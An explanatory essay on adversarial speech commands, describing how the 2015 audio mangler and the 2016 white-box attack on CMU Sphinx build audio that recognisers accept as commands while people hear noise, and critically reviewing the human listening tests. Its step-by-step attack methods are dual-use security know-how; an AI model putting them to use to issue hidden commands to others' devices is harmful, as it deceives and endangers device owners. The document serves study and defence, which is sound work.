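# Human and machine perception of adversarial speech commands

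## How people and machines turn sound into words

Adversarial speech is audio that an attacker designs so that a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text, accepts it as a particular message but people nearby don't understand it. The message is usually a command to a phone or home assistant. Some of this audio sounds like static, some like music or ordinary talk. For *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played people a set of these commands, asked them to write down what they heard, and reported 0% human understanding. For *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2022), Lepori and Firestone made new commands with the same code and asked listeners to choose between two answers. Listeners chose correctly more often than chance would predict. Both results can be true, and explaining how requires some knowledge of how recognisers and listeners each process sound.

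### One command through a recogniser of the 2010s

One of the 2016 commands was "okay google, text 12345". The recogniser was CMU Sphinx, an open-source system that several apps used at the time.

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a row of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second. A typical recogniser first filters out frequencies beyond the range of the human voice and skips stretches that are too quiet. This crude check lets through many sounds that are not speech. The Sphinx recogniser then cuts the row into frames of 410 numbers, about 26 milliseconds each, and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so each frame shares 250 numbers with the next. The frames are short because speech changes all the time. Within a window of about 25 milliseconds, it stays roughly constant, so a machine can measure it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*).

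From each frame Sphinx computes a handful of numbers that stand in for the sound from then on. These are its features, and the kind that Sphinx uses goes by the name of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The computation has five steps:

1. Weaken the low frequencies, and fade the frame out towards its edges.
2. Work out how much energy the frame has at each of 257 frequencies (a Fourier transform, with each result squared).
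3. Add these energies up in 40 bands, narrow at the low end and wide at the high end.
4. Take the logarithm of each of the 40 sums.
5. Summarise the overall shape of the 40 values with a cosine transform, and keep the first 13 terms.

Steps 3 and 4 imitate the ear. People separate low frequencies better than high ones, and the mel scale expresses this with the formula mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). A step from 200 to 300 Hz covers about 119 mels, while a step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only 24. The logarithm is there because people also notice small differences in loudness less when a sound is already loud. Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation in one line:

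MFCC(x) = C log(B ‖Ax‖²)

Here x is the frame, A does the first two steps up to the squaring, B adds up the bands and C is the cosine transform. Together they reduce a second of sound from 16,000 numbers to 1,300. Sphinx then subtracts a running average from each coefficient, which evens out changes in volume. It also appends how fast each coefficient is changing and how fast that rate is changing. This gives 39 numbers per frame, and the extra 26 are computed entirely from neighbouring frames.

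Sphinx then compares each frame with phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish one word from another. Its dictionary lists the "two" in "12345" as a T followed by a U. Sphinx splits each phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end, and for each part it stores a statistical description (a blend of eight bell curves) of the 39 numbers that part tends to produce. It uses these descriptions to score every frame against every part of every phoneme. A hidden Markov model then strings the parts together. For "two", it must pass through the beginning, middle and end of T and then of U, in that order, but it can stay in each part for any number of frames. A phoneme in normal speech lasts about a dozen frames, so "two" usually takes about 24, but the model needs only six, one for each part.

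Finally, Sphinx searches for the most probable path, keeping the 100 best candidates, and outputs the words along that path. Many recognisers also use a grammar to rank the candidates, but Carlini and colleagues left it out and let any word follow any other. Apart from the crude filter at the start, no step checks whether a human mouth could have made the sound.

Current recognisers replace most of these hand-built parts with neural networks. OpenAI's Whisper, a main example in Jurafsky and Martin's *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), still starts from 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds, but it keeps the logarithms of 128 mel bands and skips the cosine transform. An encoder network turns these into a more abstract description. A decoder network then writes the text piece by piece, using both that description and the text so far, so it works partly as a language model. HuBERT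 (2021) starts from the raw waveform and learns its own features. Around 2023 and 2024, the best systems got about 1.4% of words wrong in clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% in recordings of dinner parties. Audio-language models take sound directly into a language model that can answer it or act on it. Earlier versions passed the language model a transcript, which lost everything in the voice except the words (*MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models*, 2026). According to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), the usual design now is an audio encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, joins Whisper's encoder to a general language model (*Hearing to Translate*, 2025). Such a model receives the converted sound alongside the written prompt (*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*,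 2025), and it doesn't need a written transcript.

### What listeners draw on

The inner ear splits sound into frequencies, much as the first stage of a speech recognition system does. For both people and machines, much of what identifies a vowel lies in a few peaks of energy called formants, which depend on the shape of the mouth and throat. In a recording of "she just had a baby" that Jurafsky and Martin analyse, the first two formants are at 540 and 2,581 Hz in the vowel of "she", and at 930 and 1,860 Hz in the vowel of "had".

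Listeners can use many cues besides formants, and much of the information in them overlaps. An English speaker who stresses a word may say it louder, draw it out, or change the pitch, and often does several of these together. The noun "content" and the adjective "content" differ in which syllable is stressed, and a listener who misses the change in pitch may still notice the extra length. This duplication plausibly helps people when part of a signal is missing, although it is harder to say how much each cue contributes once the others are damaged. It is better established that people can follow one voice among several and cope well with background noise. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) compared people with neural recognisers on distorted speech. The recognisers reproduced several classic findings about human hearing, but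 under some of the harsher distortions all of them failed to recover where people did.

Timing is a separate cue. Carlini and colleagues' intuition was that people are sensitive to how long each phoneme lasts and that Sphinx hardly is, because its model can stay in a state for a long or short time with little penalty. Makers of hidden commands exploit this difference by shortening the phonemes. Listeners use pitch to tell whether a sentence is a question, which word matters and what mood the speaker is in, but pitch helps much less in telling one English phoneme from another.

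Listeners also use their knowledge of the language. No English syllable begins with "zdr", so a listener need not consider it. Someone who catches "crying over spilled" can supply "milk" without hearing it. Expectations can also change how the sound itself is heard. A person who knows what a garbled clip is meant to say will often hear it that way, an effect called priming. Because of this effect, Lepori and Firestone ran an extra experiment that withheld the answer options until the clip had finished. Recognisers have some knowledge of the language too, in Sphinx's dictionary or Whisper's decoder, but Sphinx cannot judge what a person might plausibly be saying in a particular place and at a particular moment.

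### What the features leave out

Any recogniser has to discard information, because two people saying "two" produce quite different waveforms and the recogniser should output the same word for both. But features that treat two voices alike will also treat some unexpected pairs of sounds alike.

For example, a Fourier transform of the four-sample frame 1, 2, 3, 4 gives energies of 100, 8 and 4 at the three frequencies that four samples can represent. Reversing the frame to 4, 3, 2, 1 gives the same energies. At the middle frequency, the transform yields the pair (−2, 2) for the original frame and (2, −2) for the reversed one, and the squares sum to 8 in both cases. The frames differ in phase, the point in its cycle at which each component wave starts, but the squaring in step 2 removes the phase, so every later step receives identical numbers.

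Real frames overlap, so reversing one also changes its neighbours, and the spectrum no longer matches the original exactly, though it can still be close enough for an attack to work. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that use this near-match by reversing short windows throughout a recording or scrambling the phase. Both methods leave the spectrum much as it was but add sudden jumps to the waveform, which people tend to hear as noise.

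The later steps lose more information. Adding up the energies in each band hides how the energy was spread within it. Keeping only 13 of 40 terms smooths away the fine ripples in the spectrum that reflect a voice's pitch. The designers wanted to remove pitch because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, nearly all the information about which phoneme a speaker is producing comes from the shape of the vocal tract and little comes from the vibration of the vocal folds. A good feature therefore separates the two and keeps the information about the vocal tract. The process reduces each frame from 410 numbers to 13, and most of the frames that share a given set of 13 need not sound like a voice.

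A network that starts from the raw waveform has no fixed step that deletes phase, but during training it learns to ignore some differences between sounds, and these may not be the ones people ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this idea on two research networks trained to recognise words, both of which started from a spectrum modelled on the ear. They adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of the network as a real recording did. Sounds that match at one stage also match at every later stage. Twenty listeners then tried to name the word, choosing from 793. They did much worse on sounds matched at the late stages, though the networks still recognised them. The networks were built to study hearing, not as commercial products, but the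 results make it doubtful that learned features alone remove the mismatch with human hearing.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. Lepori and Firestone divide such inputs roughly into two types. A "fooling" example would ordinarily count as meaningless, like visual static or noise, but the system classifies it as something familiar, such as a dog or the phrase "OK Google, take a picture". A "perturbed" example is an ordinary input changed slightly so that the system classifies it as something else. The system might classify an image of an orange as a missile, or a piece of music as "Call 911 now", and people may not notice the change.

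Not everyone would call the first type, hidden commands, adversarial examples. Stricter definitions require an adversarial example to closely resemble the original it was made from. A hiss that replaces a spoken command does not, so under those definitions it would be a misclassification but not an adversarial one. Lepori and Firestone use the broader definition, which requires only the attacker's intention and the system's mistake, so it easily includes hidden commands.

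It is not always clear whether a recogniser has made a mistake. Turning music into a command is plainly an error, because anyone can still hear the music, but turning noise into a command is an error only if the noise contains no speech, and people usually judge that by listening. Carlini and colleagues define the problem formally as finding a sound x that produces the desired text and belongs to the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. Only listening tests can settle whether a given clip belongs to that set. If people do hear speech in the clip, the recogniser has done something closer to making out a very bad recording than to making a mistake.

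### Why the listener matters

A phone that accepts commands from any voice in the room will also accept them from a loudspeaker or an online video, and those commands could post the owner's location, switch on airplane mode or open a malicious web page. An owner who hears a stranger's voice say "open this page" can cancel the command. Attackers have a reason to hide the command, because the owner might then not know to cancel it.

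Abdullah and colleagues assume a victim who is close by but not listening for an attack, who may hear the sound but cannot decipher it and therefore does not know that anything is wrong. The "therefore" is open to question. A person can fail to decipher a sound and still find it suspicious. Lepori and Firestone give the example of someone who hears mostly nonsense but picks out "9-1-1", and who may then have a fair idea of what the phone is about to do. At least four questions are at stake, and a single figure for "human understanding" mixes them up:

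- Can people write the words down? This demands the most, since the listener has to produce the whole message with no hints.
- Can they tell that the sound is speech? Anyone who has overheard a conversation in a foreign language has done this without managing the first.
- Can they understand what is said? Understanding can be partial, and a few words may be enough to act on.
- Can they notice an attack? For this the listener has to connect the sound with the device. An odd burst of noise just before the phone lights up might be enough, with no speech recognised at all, while a perfectly clear command from a television in the next room might go unremarked.

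## How a command is made that a machine accepts and listeners hear as noise

Researchers published two ways of making such a command in 2015 and 2016. One starts from an ordinary recording and removes much of what the recogniser does not measure. The other needs no recording and works backwards from what the recogniser has stored about each phoneme. Both date from the period of Sphinx and its 13 coefficients, and the second would not work unchanged on a current system. They still matter here because the disputed listening tests used clips from this work.

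### The audio mangler

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a machine could recognise speech in a sound that people heard only as noise. The title is a phrase that Google's phone assistant often mistook for "OK Google". They attacked Google's recogniser without knowing how it worked inside (a black-box attack), assuming only that it reduced sound to MFCCs or something similar, as most recognisers did at the time.

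The audio mangler is a program that computes the features of a spoken command, then reverses the computation to build a new sound from the features alone. The features don't fully specify the phase or the spread of energy within each band, so the program has to make these up, and the made-up parts come out as noise.

A recogniser computes roughly the same features from the new sound as from the original. A listener has more trouble understanding it, because the pitch of the voice and much of the fine detail in the spectrum are missing or masked. Carlini and colleagues, who reused the mangler a year later, describe the aim as removing whatever the recogniser does not use but a person might rely on. The mangler can also compute the features with fewer bands or coefficients than usual, so that even less of the original survives.

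Vaidya and colleagues found by trial and error how coarse to make the features, which had to be coarse enough that people could not understand the command but fine enough that the machine still recognised it. They submitted mangled commands to Google's recogniser, compared the transcripts with those of the unmangled commands, and narrowed the settings by hand. Two of them then listened to about 500 candidates each and kept 105 between them. The team used paid online listeners to cut the list further, favouring clips that the listeners found hard to understand. Every remaining clip worked on the one phone they tried, in a fairly quiet room with the loudspeakers about 30 centimetres away.

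The finished clips are therefore the hardest to understand of many candidates, and the mangler's typical output would be easier to follow. The selection also depends on rather unreliable human judgement, since the person choosing already knows what the clip is meant to say. Abdullah and colleagues keep the wording of their clips off the web page where they post them, because anyone who knows the text understands the audio at once. Carlini and colleagues judged their mangled version of "call 911" unintelligible, but most of their listeners understood it. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of managing priming, which is puzzling because priming should have made the clip clearer to the researchers than to anyone else. Their other suggestion, that Americans know the phrase very well, fits better.

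For the 2016 tests they played the commands to two phones running a newer version of Google's recogniser, with recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall in the background. The phones got these numbers of commands right:

| Command | Ordinary version | Mangled version |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| "turn on airplane mode" | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| "call 911" | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

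The phones recognised 85% of the ordinary commands and 60% of the mangled ones, so mangling makes commands harder for machines to recognise too. "OK Google" is the exception, probably a special case because it is the phrase that wakes the phone. Abdullah and colleagues left such phrases out of their own tests, saying that every major system is tuned to detect its own. In a larger run by Carlini and colleagues to try out defences, Google's recogniser correctly transcribed about 42% of 27,589 mangled recordings of ordinary sentences. Beyond three and a half metres, the phones no longer detected any speech.

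### Two waveforms with the same features

The mangler works only because very different sounds can have the same features. Reversing the frame 1, 2, 3, 4 changed only its phase. A small calculation shows how two frames can also differ in energy and still have the same features.

Take frames of four numbers again, and leave out the weighting that Sphinx applies at the start. For a frame a, b, c, d, the Fourier transform gives these energies:

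- lowest frequency: (a + b + c + d)²
- middle frequency: (a − c)² + (b − d)²
- highest frequency: (a − b + c − d)²

Now sort the three frequencies into two bands. The lowest has a band to itself and the other two share one, in the spirit of the mel scale, whose bands are wider at the top. Compare a click (a single jump followed by silence) with a step (two high values, then two low ones):

| | Click: 4, 0, 0, 0 | Step: 3, 3, −1, −1 |
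|---|---|---|
| Energy at the lowest frequency | 16 | 16 |
| Energy at the middle frequency | 16 | 32 |
| Energy at the highest frequency | 16 | 0 |
| Low band | 16 | 16 |
| High band (middle + highest) | 32 | 32 |
| Logarithms of the bands (base 2) | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |

The click spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, while the step has none at the highest frequency. Adding up the energy in the high band removes this difference. The cosine transform that follows receives only 4 and 5 in both cases, so the later results are the same too, whatever statistical model or grammar is used.

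Many other frames also produce the features 4 and 5, because a frame has four numbers and has to meet only two conditions to produce them. An attacker who wants those features can choose any of these frames, including the one that sounds least like a voice.

### Working backwards from the model

Carlini and colleagues used this freedom more directly in their white-box attack on Sphinx. They knew its dictionary, exactly how it computed features, and every bell curve it used to describe each phoneme.

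Their first attempt kept a recorded command as the target. For each frame of the recording they looked for a new waveform x that made this quantity as small as possible:

(MFCC(x) − y)² · z

Here y stands for the 13 coefficients of the recorded frame and z for the weight given to each coefficient. This method did no better than the mangler, although the attackers now knew exactly which features to match. Perhaps this is because a sound that faithfully copies a recording's features also copies its timing and the changing shape of the speaker's mouth, which a listener can use too.

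So they dropped the recording. They looked up the phonemes of the phrase in Sphinx's dictionary and worked through the three parts of each, which are the states of the hidden Markov model. A frame gets a high score if its 39 numbers lie near the middle of one of the eight bell curves (Gaussians) for that state, and it makes no difference whether any person has ever produced such numbers. The attack picks one curve for each state and then looks for features that make the following score as large as possible:

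∏ᵢ exp { Σⱼ [αᵢⱼ − (yᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ)²] / σᵢⱼ }

The symbols have these meanings:

- i counts the frames, and j counts the 39 numbers within a frame.
- yᵢⱼ is the jth number of frame i, which the attacker wants to find.
- μᵢⱼ is the middle of the chosen curve for that number.
- σᵢⱼ is the spread of the curve, so a small σ means that Sphinx expects values close to the middle.
- αᵢⱼ expresses how much weight the curve carries in the model.
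- ∏ multiplies over all frames, and Σ adds over the 39 numbers.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Once the attacker has settled on a curve, α and σ are constants, and the highest score goes to the features with the smallest total of

(yᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ)² / σᵢⱼ

This is the squared distance from the middle of each curve, with more weight where the curve is narrow. Missing the middle by 2 costs 4 points if the spread is 1, and only 1 point if the spread is 4. (A textbook Gaussian divides by twice the square of σ. That changes the weights, though not the idea.)

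The attacker can't choose all 39 numbers freely, because 26 of them are rates of change that follow from the neighbouring frames. If xᵢ is the set of 13 coefficients for frame i, the full set is

yᵢ = (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₂ − xᵢ₋₂, (xᵢ₊₃ − xᵢ₋₁) − (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₃))

Changing one frame's coefficients therefore changes the description of seven frames, that frame and the three on either side of it. A choice that suits the current phoneme may spoil the next one. The attacker can still solve the problem exactly with least squares, the method that fits a straight line to scattered points, because the formula only adds and subtracts and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares.

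The attack builds the command one frame at a time. For each frame, it tries each of the eight curves, works out the best next coefficients for each, and keeps the curve with the best score. It could in principle solve for the whole command at once, but Sphinx keeps only 100 candidates and would drop the best overall command if its opening ranked 101st or lower.

Once the attack has target coefficients, it uses gradient descent to find a sound that produces them. It repeatedly makes small changes to the waveform that bring its coefficients closer to the target, stopping when they are close enough. If the match isn't exact, the attack plans the next frame from the coefficients it actually got, so that later frames can make up for the error.

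Each frame has 410 numbers, but the previous frame already fixes the first 250. That leaves 160 to choose and only 13 coefficients to match. By a loose count, about 147 degrees of freedom remain in each frame, and nothing in the search favors waveforms that a human throat could produce. The researchers describe the results as sounding similar to white noise.

Even so, the commands are not arbitrary noise. Sphinx's bell curves summarise recordings of real speakers, so a waveform that lands near the middle of one curve after another roughly follows the changing spectrum of someone saying the phrase. A listener may be able to pick up some of this.

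### Shortening the phonemes

The attack is also designed to shorten each phoneme from about a dozen frames to four, or from roughly 120 milliseconds to 40. This raises the rate from about 8 phonemes a second to 25.

Sphinx can handle hurried phonemes because its model may stay in each state for any number of frames. A frame's score depends mainly on how well it fits its state, and hardly at all on how many similar frames came before, so a hurried phoneme can score about as well per frame as a normal one.

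Carlini and colleagues did not test their intuition that listeners are less tolerant, but Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fast speech is harder to follow. Abdullah and colleagues sped up commands in their own attack, but they doubted that speed alone would hide the words, so they added other distortions.

It is hard to say how much the shortening contributed. Unlike the failed first attempt, the improved attack targets the model's states instead of a recording, and it also shortens the phonemes. Carlini and colleagues report no listening test that separates the effects of these two changes. Testing a clip made from the model's states with phonemes of normal length, or a mangled recording played at the faster speed, would have helped.

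Sphinx also made mistakes while the researchers were looking for the shortest workable phonemes. They listed 16 transcripts that Sphinx produced for "okay google, text 12345", and only one contains all five digits, counting "for" as "four" because Sphinx could not tell them apart. Ten read "one three for five", without the "two", and two others have "who" in its place. The researchers then gave the difficult words more frames, and Sphinx recognised over 90% of the phrases when it received them directly as audio files.

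The clip they finally played through a loudspeaker, "okay google, take a picture", has 101 frames and lasts about one second. The phrase has 17 phonemes in a standard American pronunciation, or nearly six frames per phoneme. This is about twice the normal speed, not three times, so the clip does not quite test four-frame phonemes.

### What the white-box attack needed

A file that worked when the researchers fed it straight into Sphinx stopped working when they played it aloud. The search tends to produce sharp spikes that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce, and the room and the microphone change the sound further. To make a clip that worked when played aloud, the researchers had to include a real loudspeaker in the search and correct for what it did to the sound. This slowed the method so much that, by their estimate, a clip usually took nearly 30 hours. "Okay google, take a picture" took 32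 hours, or about 19 minutes of computation for each hundredth of a second of sound.

They then played the finished clip 100 times from half a metre away, in a large room with almost no background noise. Sphinx recognised it 82 times. This measures how reliably Sphinx recognised one successful clip, not how often the method would work with other phrases, at other distances or in a noisier room.

In response to the complaint about time, Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker has to make the clip only once and can then reuse it indefinitely on the same loudspeaker. Needing the same loudspeaker is a severe restriction, because the attacker would have to control it as well as know how the victim's recogniser works internally. Abdullah and colleagues make this criticism and add that the method only works against recognisers built on Gaussians, like Sphinx, which neural networks were already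 replacing.

Abdullah and colleagues found another possible weakness in the 2016 clips when they ran two of them through a standard program that separates speech from silence and noise. Many systems use such a program to trim a recording before they transcribe it. The program marked nearly everything in the two clips as speech, including the stretches of pure noise between words. The researchers expect this extra noise to cause transcription errors on systems that trim their input, but they did not test the clips on such a system.

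### Neural recognisers

Carlini and colleagues presented their attack in August 2016 and left neural networks to later work. Much of their method has no counterpart in a neural recogniser such as Whisper, which stores no bell curves to aim at and has no rule that a phoneme must pass through three parts in order. But gradient descent requires only a way to work out how a small change in the waveform affects the result, and a neural network whose inner workings are known provides that.

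Abdullah and colleagues showed in 2019 that neural recognisers were also vulnerable to such commands. They distorted existing recordings instead of rebuilding sounds from features, and found working clips for all ten recognisers they tried, usually within minutes. One of the ten was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a neural network that learns its own features. This is strong evidence that systems of that time accepted such clips, but much weaker evidence that people hear them as noise, because the team ran no listening test. They argued from research on hearing that their clips must be harder to understand than those of 2016, since people cope well with added noise and badly with a broken-up signal.

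The closest case of rebuilding a sound from what a neural network computes is in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances*, by Feather and colleagues. They used gradient descent, as in the white-box attack, but to match the activity inside a network instead of bell curves. They accepted a sound only if its activity matched the original's far better than the activity of two random recordings matched each other, and if the network still gave the same word. People struggled to recognise the sounds matched at the network's late stages, which sounded like noise. The study was not about attacks, but an attacker would want much the same kind of sound.

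Two of the paper's other findings suggest limits to such a method. Adversarial training, in which a network practises on inputs altered to fool it, generally made the matched sounds easier for people to recognise, although the late-stage ones were still much harder to recognise than real speech. When people could not recognise a sound made for one network, other networks tended to fail on it too. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, and a noise-like clip made for one recogniser might well fail against another.

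Both networks in that study only name single words, which is a much simpler task than transcribing whatever someone says. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reviews the result two years later and describes the same two networks as its evidence about sound. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the study with a full speech recogniser such as Whisper, or with an audio-language model.

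Whisper's first stage would leave an attacker less room than Sphinx's did. It keeps 128 numbers per frame where Sphinx keeps 13, and each frame brings 160 new samples. By the same rough count as before, the slack shrinks from about 147 numbers per frame to about 32. Sound rebuilt from those 128 bands would probably still be fairly easy to understand. To make a command that people hear as noise, an attacker would have to go beyond this first stage and exploit differences that the encoder has learned to ignore, as Feather and colleagues did with smaller networks.

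## Can listeners write down what they hear?

In free transcription, a listener hears a clip and writes down the words, with no options to choose from. The 2015 and 2016 studies of noise-like commands both measured human understanding this way. The method suits these studies because a recogniser also transcribes speech, so researchers can compare the human and machine scores. But they have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, and that decision can change the result considerably.

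### The 2015 test

Vaidya and colleagues tested five commands: "OK Google", "open xkcd.com", "show facebook.com", a command to call an eleven-digit number, and "send text to 1234567890 how are you doing". They recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person got four clips, each of a different command, some mangled and some ordinary. The team told listeners that the clips contained human speech, possibly altered by a program, and asked for a best guess where a clip made no sense. Listeners could replay the clips, and they earned 11 cents per transcription plus 5 cents if it was correct. The team collected between 114 and 179 transcriptions of each mangled command.

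To score an answer, the researchers converted it to phonemes and counted the fewest changes (adding, dropping or swapping a phoneme) that would turn it into the real command. They divided that count by the number of phonemes in the command, so a perfect answer scores 0 and a blank one scores 1. "OK Google" has eight phonemes in a standard American pronunciation, three in "OK" and five in "Google". One listener wrote "Okay cool cool". Correcting that takes four changes: two K's become G's, one L is dropped, and the "oo" of the second "cool" becomes the weak vowel in the last syllable of "Google". The score is 4/8, or 0.5.

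More than 95% of listeners transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. The median score for the mangled version was 1, no better than writing nothing. Answers for that version included "cookie coo coo", "Seek approval", "i hate you all" and "ho hee hoo ha", and only nine were exactly "OK Google".

The longer commands were much less well hidden. Most people who heard the mangled text-message command wrote "send text" or something close to it, such as "syntax", followed by most or all of the digits. They tended to miss only the end, writing "thank you" or "right away" instead of "how are you doing". Many who heard the mangled Facebook command wrote nonsense that ended in "dot com", such as "small press button dot com". Although these transcriptions were wrong, a phone owner who heard that much would know that something was sending a text or opening a web page. Vaidya and colleagues also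 found a smaller gap between ordinary and mangled versions for the call and text commands, and suggest that length and context gave listeners clues.

The phone-number command shows how much the scoring rule matters. Only one of the 81 transcriptions of the ordinary recording has "call" followed by all eleven digits in the right order. Many people wrote 145-987-6543 instead. One of the 114 transcriptions of the mangled version is also completely right. A rule that accepted only perfect answers would score both versions at about 1% and suggest that people could not understand ordinary speech.

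### Mangled commands in 2016

Carlini and colleagues used the same website and instructions but scored answers by meaning. Four of them read each transcription beside the real command and judged whether the two meant the same thing, without knowing whether the listener had heard the ordinary or the mangled version. "Activate airplane functionality" would count as understanding "turn on airplane mode". Any two judges agreed more than 95% of the time. No listener heard both versions of a command, because the ordinary one would have revealed what the mangled one said. Listeners earned $1.80 for a set of clips and 20 cents for each correct answer.

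| Command | People, ordinary | People, mangled | Phones, ordinary | Phones, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 89% | 22% | 90% | 95% |
| "turn on airplane mode" | 69% | 24% | 75% | 45% |
| "call 911" | 87% | 94% | 90% | 40% |

Only "OK Google" worked as a hidden command should. People understood the mangled version a quarter as often as the ordinary one, while phones recognized it no less often. Mangling "turn on airplane mode" reduced recognition by both people and phones, but the drop was larger for people.

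People understood the mangled "call 911" more than twice as often as the phones did, the opposite of the intended result. Carlini and colleagues had picked this clip by ear and thought it unintelligible, but they already knew the words, so their own listening was a poor test. They recommend several rounds of testing with paid listeners before settling on a clip, and they point out that any attacker could do this too.

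The apparent improvement from 87% to 94% probably means little. The percentages come from counts such as 246 of 260, which seem to be counts of judgements rather than people. An appendix lists 65 transcriptions of the mangled "call 911", exactly a quarter of 260, which fits four judges reading each one. With 65 transcriptions of the mangled version and 81 of the other, a gap of seven points could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that mangling this command did not make it noticeably harder to understand.

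Across all three commands, the judges accepted 41% of the transcriptions of the mangled versions and 81% of those of the ordinary versions. Without "call 911", the figure for the mangled versions drops to 24%.

The appendix scores the same transcriptions by sound. An answer counts as a success if its distance from the real command is below 0.5, which roughly means the listener got more than half the phonemes. The success rate hardly changes for "OK Google" (24%) or "call 911" (95%), but it nearly doubles for "turn on airplane mode", from 24% to 47%. About a quarter of the people who heard that clip therefore seem to have caught much of its sound but not its meaning.

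### The white-box commands

The famous 0% figure comes from the white-box attack, in which the researchers built sounds from Sphinx's own description of each phoneme. Each of the three commands began with "okay google" and told the phone to take a picture, text the number 12345, or visit evil.com. Carlini and colleagues collected 377 transcriptions of these commands and 310 of phrases that a person had spoken normally, and judged both sets by meaning, as before. They accepted one of the 377, or 0.3%, which rounds to 0%.

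They also report some looser measures of the same answers:

| What counts as success | Ordinary speech | White-box commands |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the command | 74% (230 of 310) | 0.3% (1 of 377) |
| About half the phonemes or more | 97% (297 of 310) | 10% (37 of 377) |
| At least one word in common | not reported | 25% |

By either of the first two measures, the gap between ordinary speech and the hidden commands is very large, and no reasonable scoring rule would close it. The white-box clips were also far harder than the mangled ones. Still, a score of 10% is above 0%, and a quarter of the answers contained at least one correct word. Some of those words may have been lucky guesses or common ones like "a" and "to". Getting half the phonemes of a whole phrase by luck is less likely, though a person can reproduce the sounds of a phrase without understanding it. These looser scores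 suggest that some listeners picked up fragments that the 0% figure doesn't count.

### A hidden command between two spoken phrases

Listeners who are told that a clip contains speech, and who are paid for a best guess, will look for words in it. Their answers can't show whether they would have taken the sound for speech on their own. Carlini and colleagues therefore ran a second study, using recordings with a white-box command between two human-spoken phrases. They asked listeners to transcribe each recording to see whether they would try to write something for the command or skip it.

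Listeners transcribed the two spoken phrases with 80% accuracy, and 24% of listeners tried to transcribe the part between them. The researchers concluded that most listeners "believed our audio was not speech".

The 24% who tried to transcribe the command presumably heard something like speech. Some of the other 76% may have heard only noise, while others may have heard a voice but left it out because they couldn't understand it. Placing the command between two clear phrases probably made listeners more likely to leave it out, because a badly distorted voice sounds like interference next to ordinary speech. The study did not ask listeners what they thought the sound was.

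Testing listeners on plain noise in the middle position and on real speech too muffled to understand would have helped, but the paper describes neither comparison. If 24% of listeners had also written something for plain noise, their attempts at the hidden command would not show that they heard speech in it. Skipping the hidden command would not show that people took it for noise if most of them had also skipped the muffled speech. The paper also does not report how many people took part.

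So 24% is better read as a rough minimum for the share of listeners who heard speech, because some of the others may have heard it too. When Lepori and Firestone later asked people directly which of two clips contained speech, the listeners did better than chance.

### The 2022 check

Lepori and Firestone argue that free transcription misses much of what listeners know. To check whether their clips were simply easier than those of 2016, they ran their own transcription test with one clip from each of their five experiments. They had made all five clips with the 2016 white-box code, skipping the correction for loudspeakers to make the clips as hard to understand as possible. One hundred people heard either these clips or clean computer-generated speech with the same words, and could play each clip only once. Another hundred could play the clips as often as they liked.

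| | Clean speech | Adversarial speech |
|---|---|---|
| One play | 97% correct | 0.6% correct |
| Unlimited plays | 99.1% correct | 0% correct |

This closely matches the 2016 result, from a different team using different phrases, including well-known sayings and small sums. It also rules out the explanation that the clips had become easier. Nobody could write down this kind of clip, however many times it was played, but listeners scored above chance when choosing between two answers.

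Vaidya et al. and Carlini et al. both describe their results as conservative, because their listeners could replay the clips and earned money for correct answers, while a victim might hear the command once and unprepared. In the 2022 test, replaying did not help at all, though it may still help with milder distortions like those of the mangler, where more of the voice survives. Being paid to listen closely probably gives test listeners some advantage. But an owner sitting next to a phone has context that the test listeners lacked. Phones accept a fairly small range of commands, so an owner who suspects an attack can guess at the likely ones.

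Lepori and Firestone think the weakness is in combining free transcription with a "percent correct" score. They allow that a finer analysis of the same answers might reveal more understanding. The phoneme scores from 2016 are a simple analysis of this kind, and they did reveal a little more.

### Arguing without a listening test

Abdullah and colleagues defend their decision not to test their 2019 clips on listeners. They argue that researchers can't control a listener's age, first language, hearing, headphones or surroundings in an online study, and that any of these could affect the result. They add that a small study of their own would amount to "merely reporting anecdotes". They rely instead on published research about hearing, including the finding that people hear high frequencies as louder. They also compared the spectrum of one of their clips with that of a 2016 clip, which had most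 of its energy at low frequencies. Their own clip was strong across the range, including the high frequencies that they expect to draw attention away from the words.

The complaint about online testing is partly fair. Poor headphones or unfamiliar English could lower everyone's scores, and perhaps they partly explain why the judges in 2016 accepted only 74% of the transcriptions of ordinary speech. But listeners from the same website heard both kinds of clip, presumably on a similar mix of equipment, and the difference between 74% for ordinary speech and 0.3% for adversarial clips is far too large for headphones to explain.

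General research on hearing can indicate which distortions should make speech harder to follow, but not how many people will understand a particular clip of "open the door". Abdullah and colleagues narrowed about 20,000 candidate clips to fewer than ten by the strength of the distortion, and they suggest picking the worst-sounding one by ear. The same kind of judgement went wrong with "call 911". Lepori and Firestone had the opposite impression of Abdullah and colleagues' clips, though it too was only an impression, and mention in passing that they "subjectively sound speechlike".

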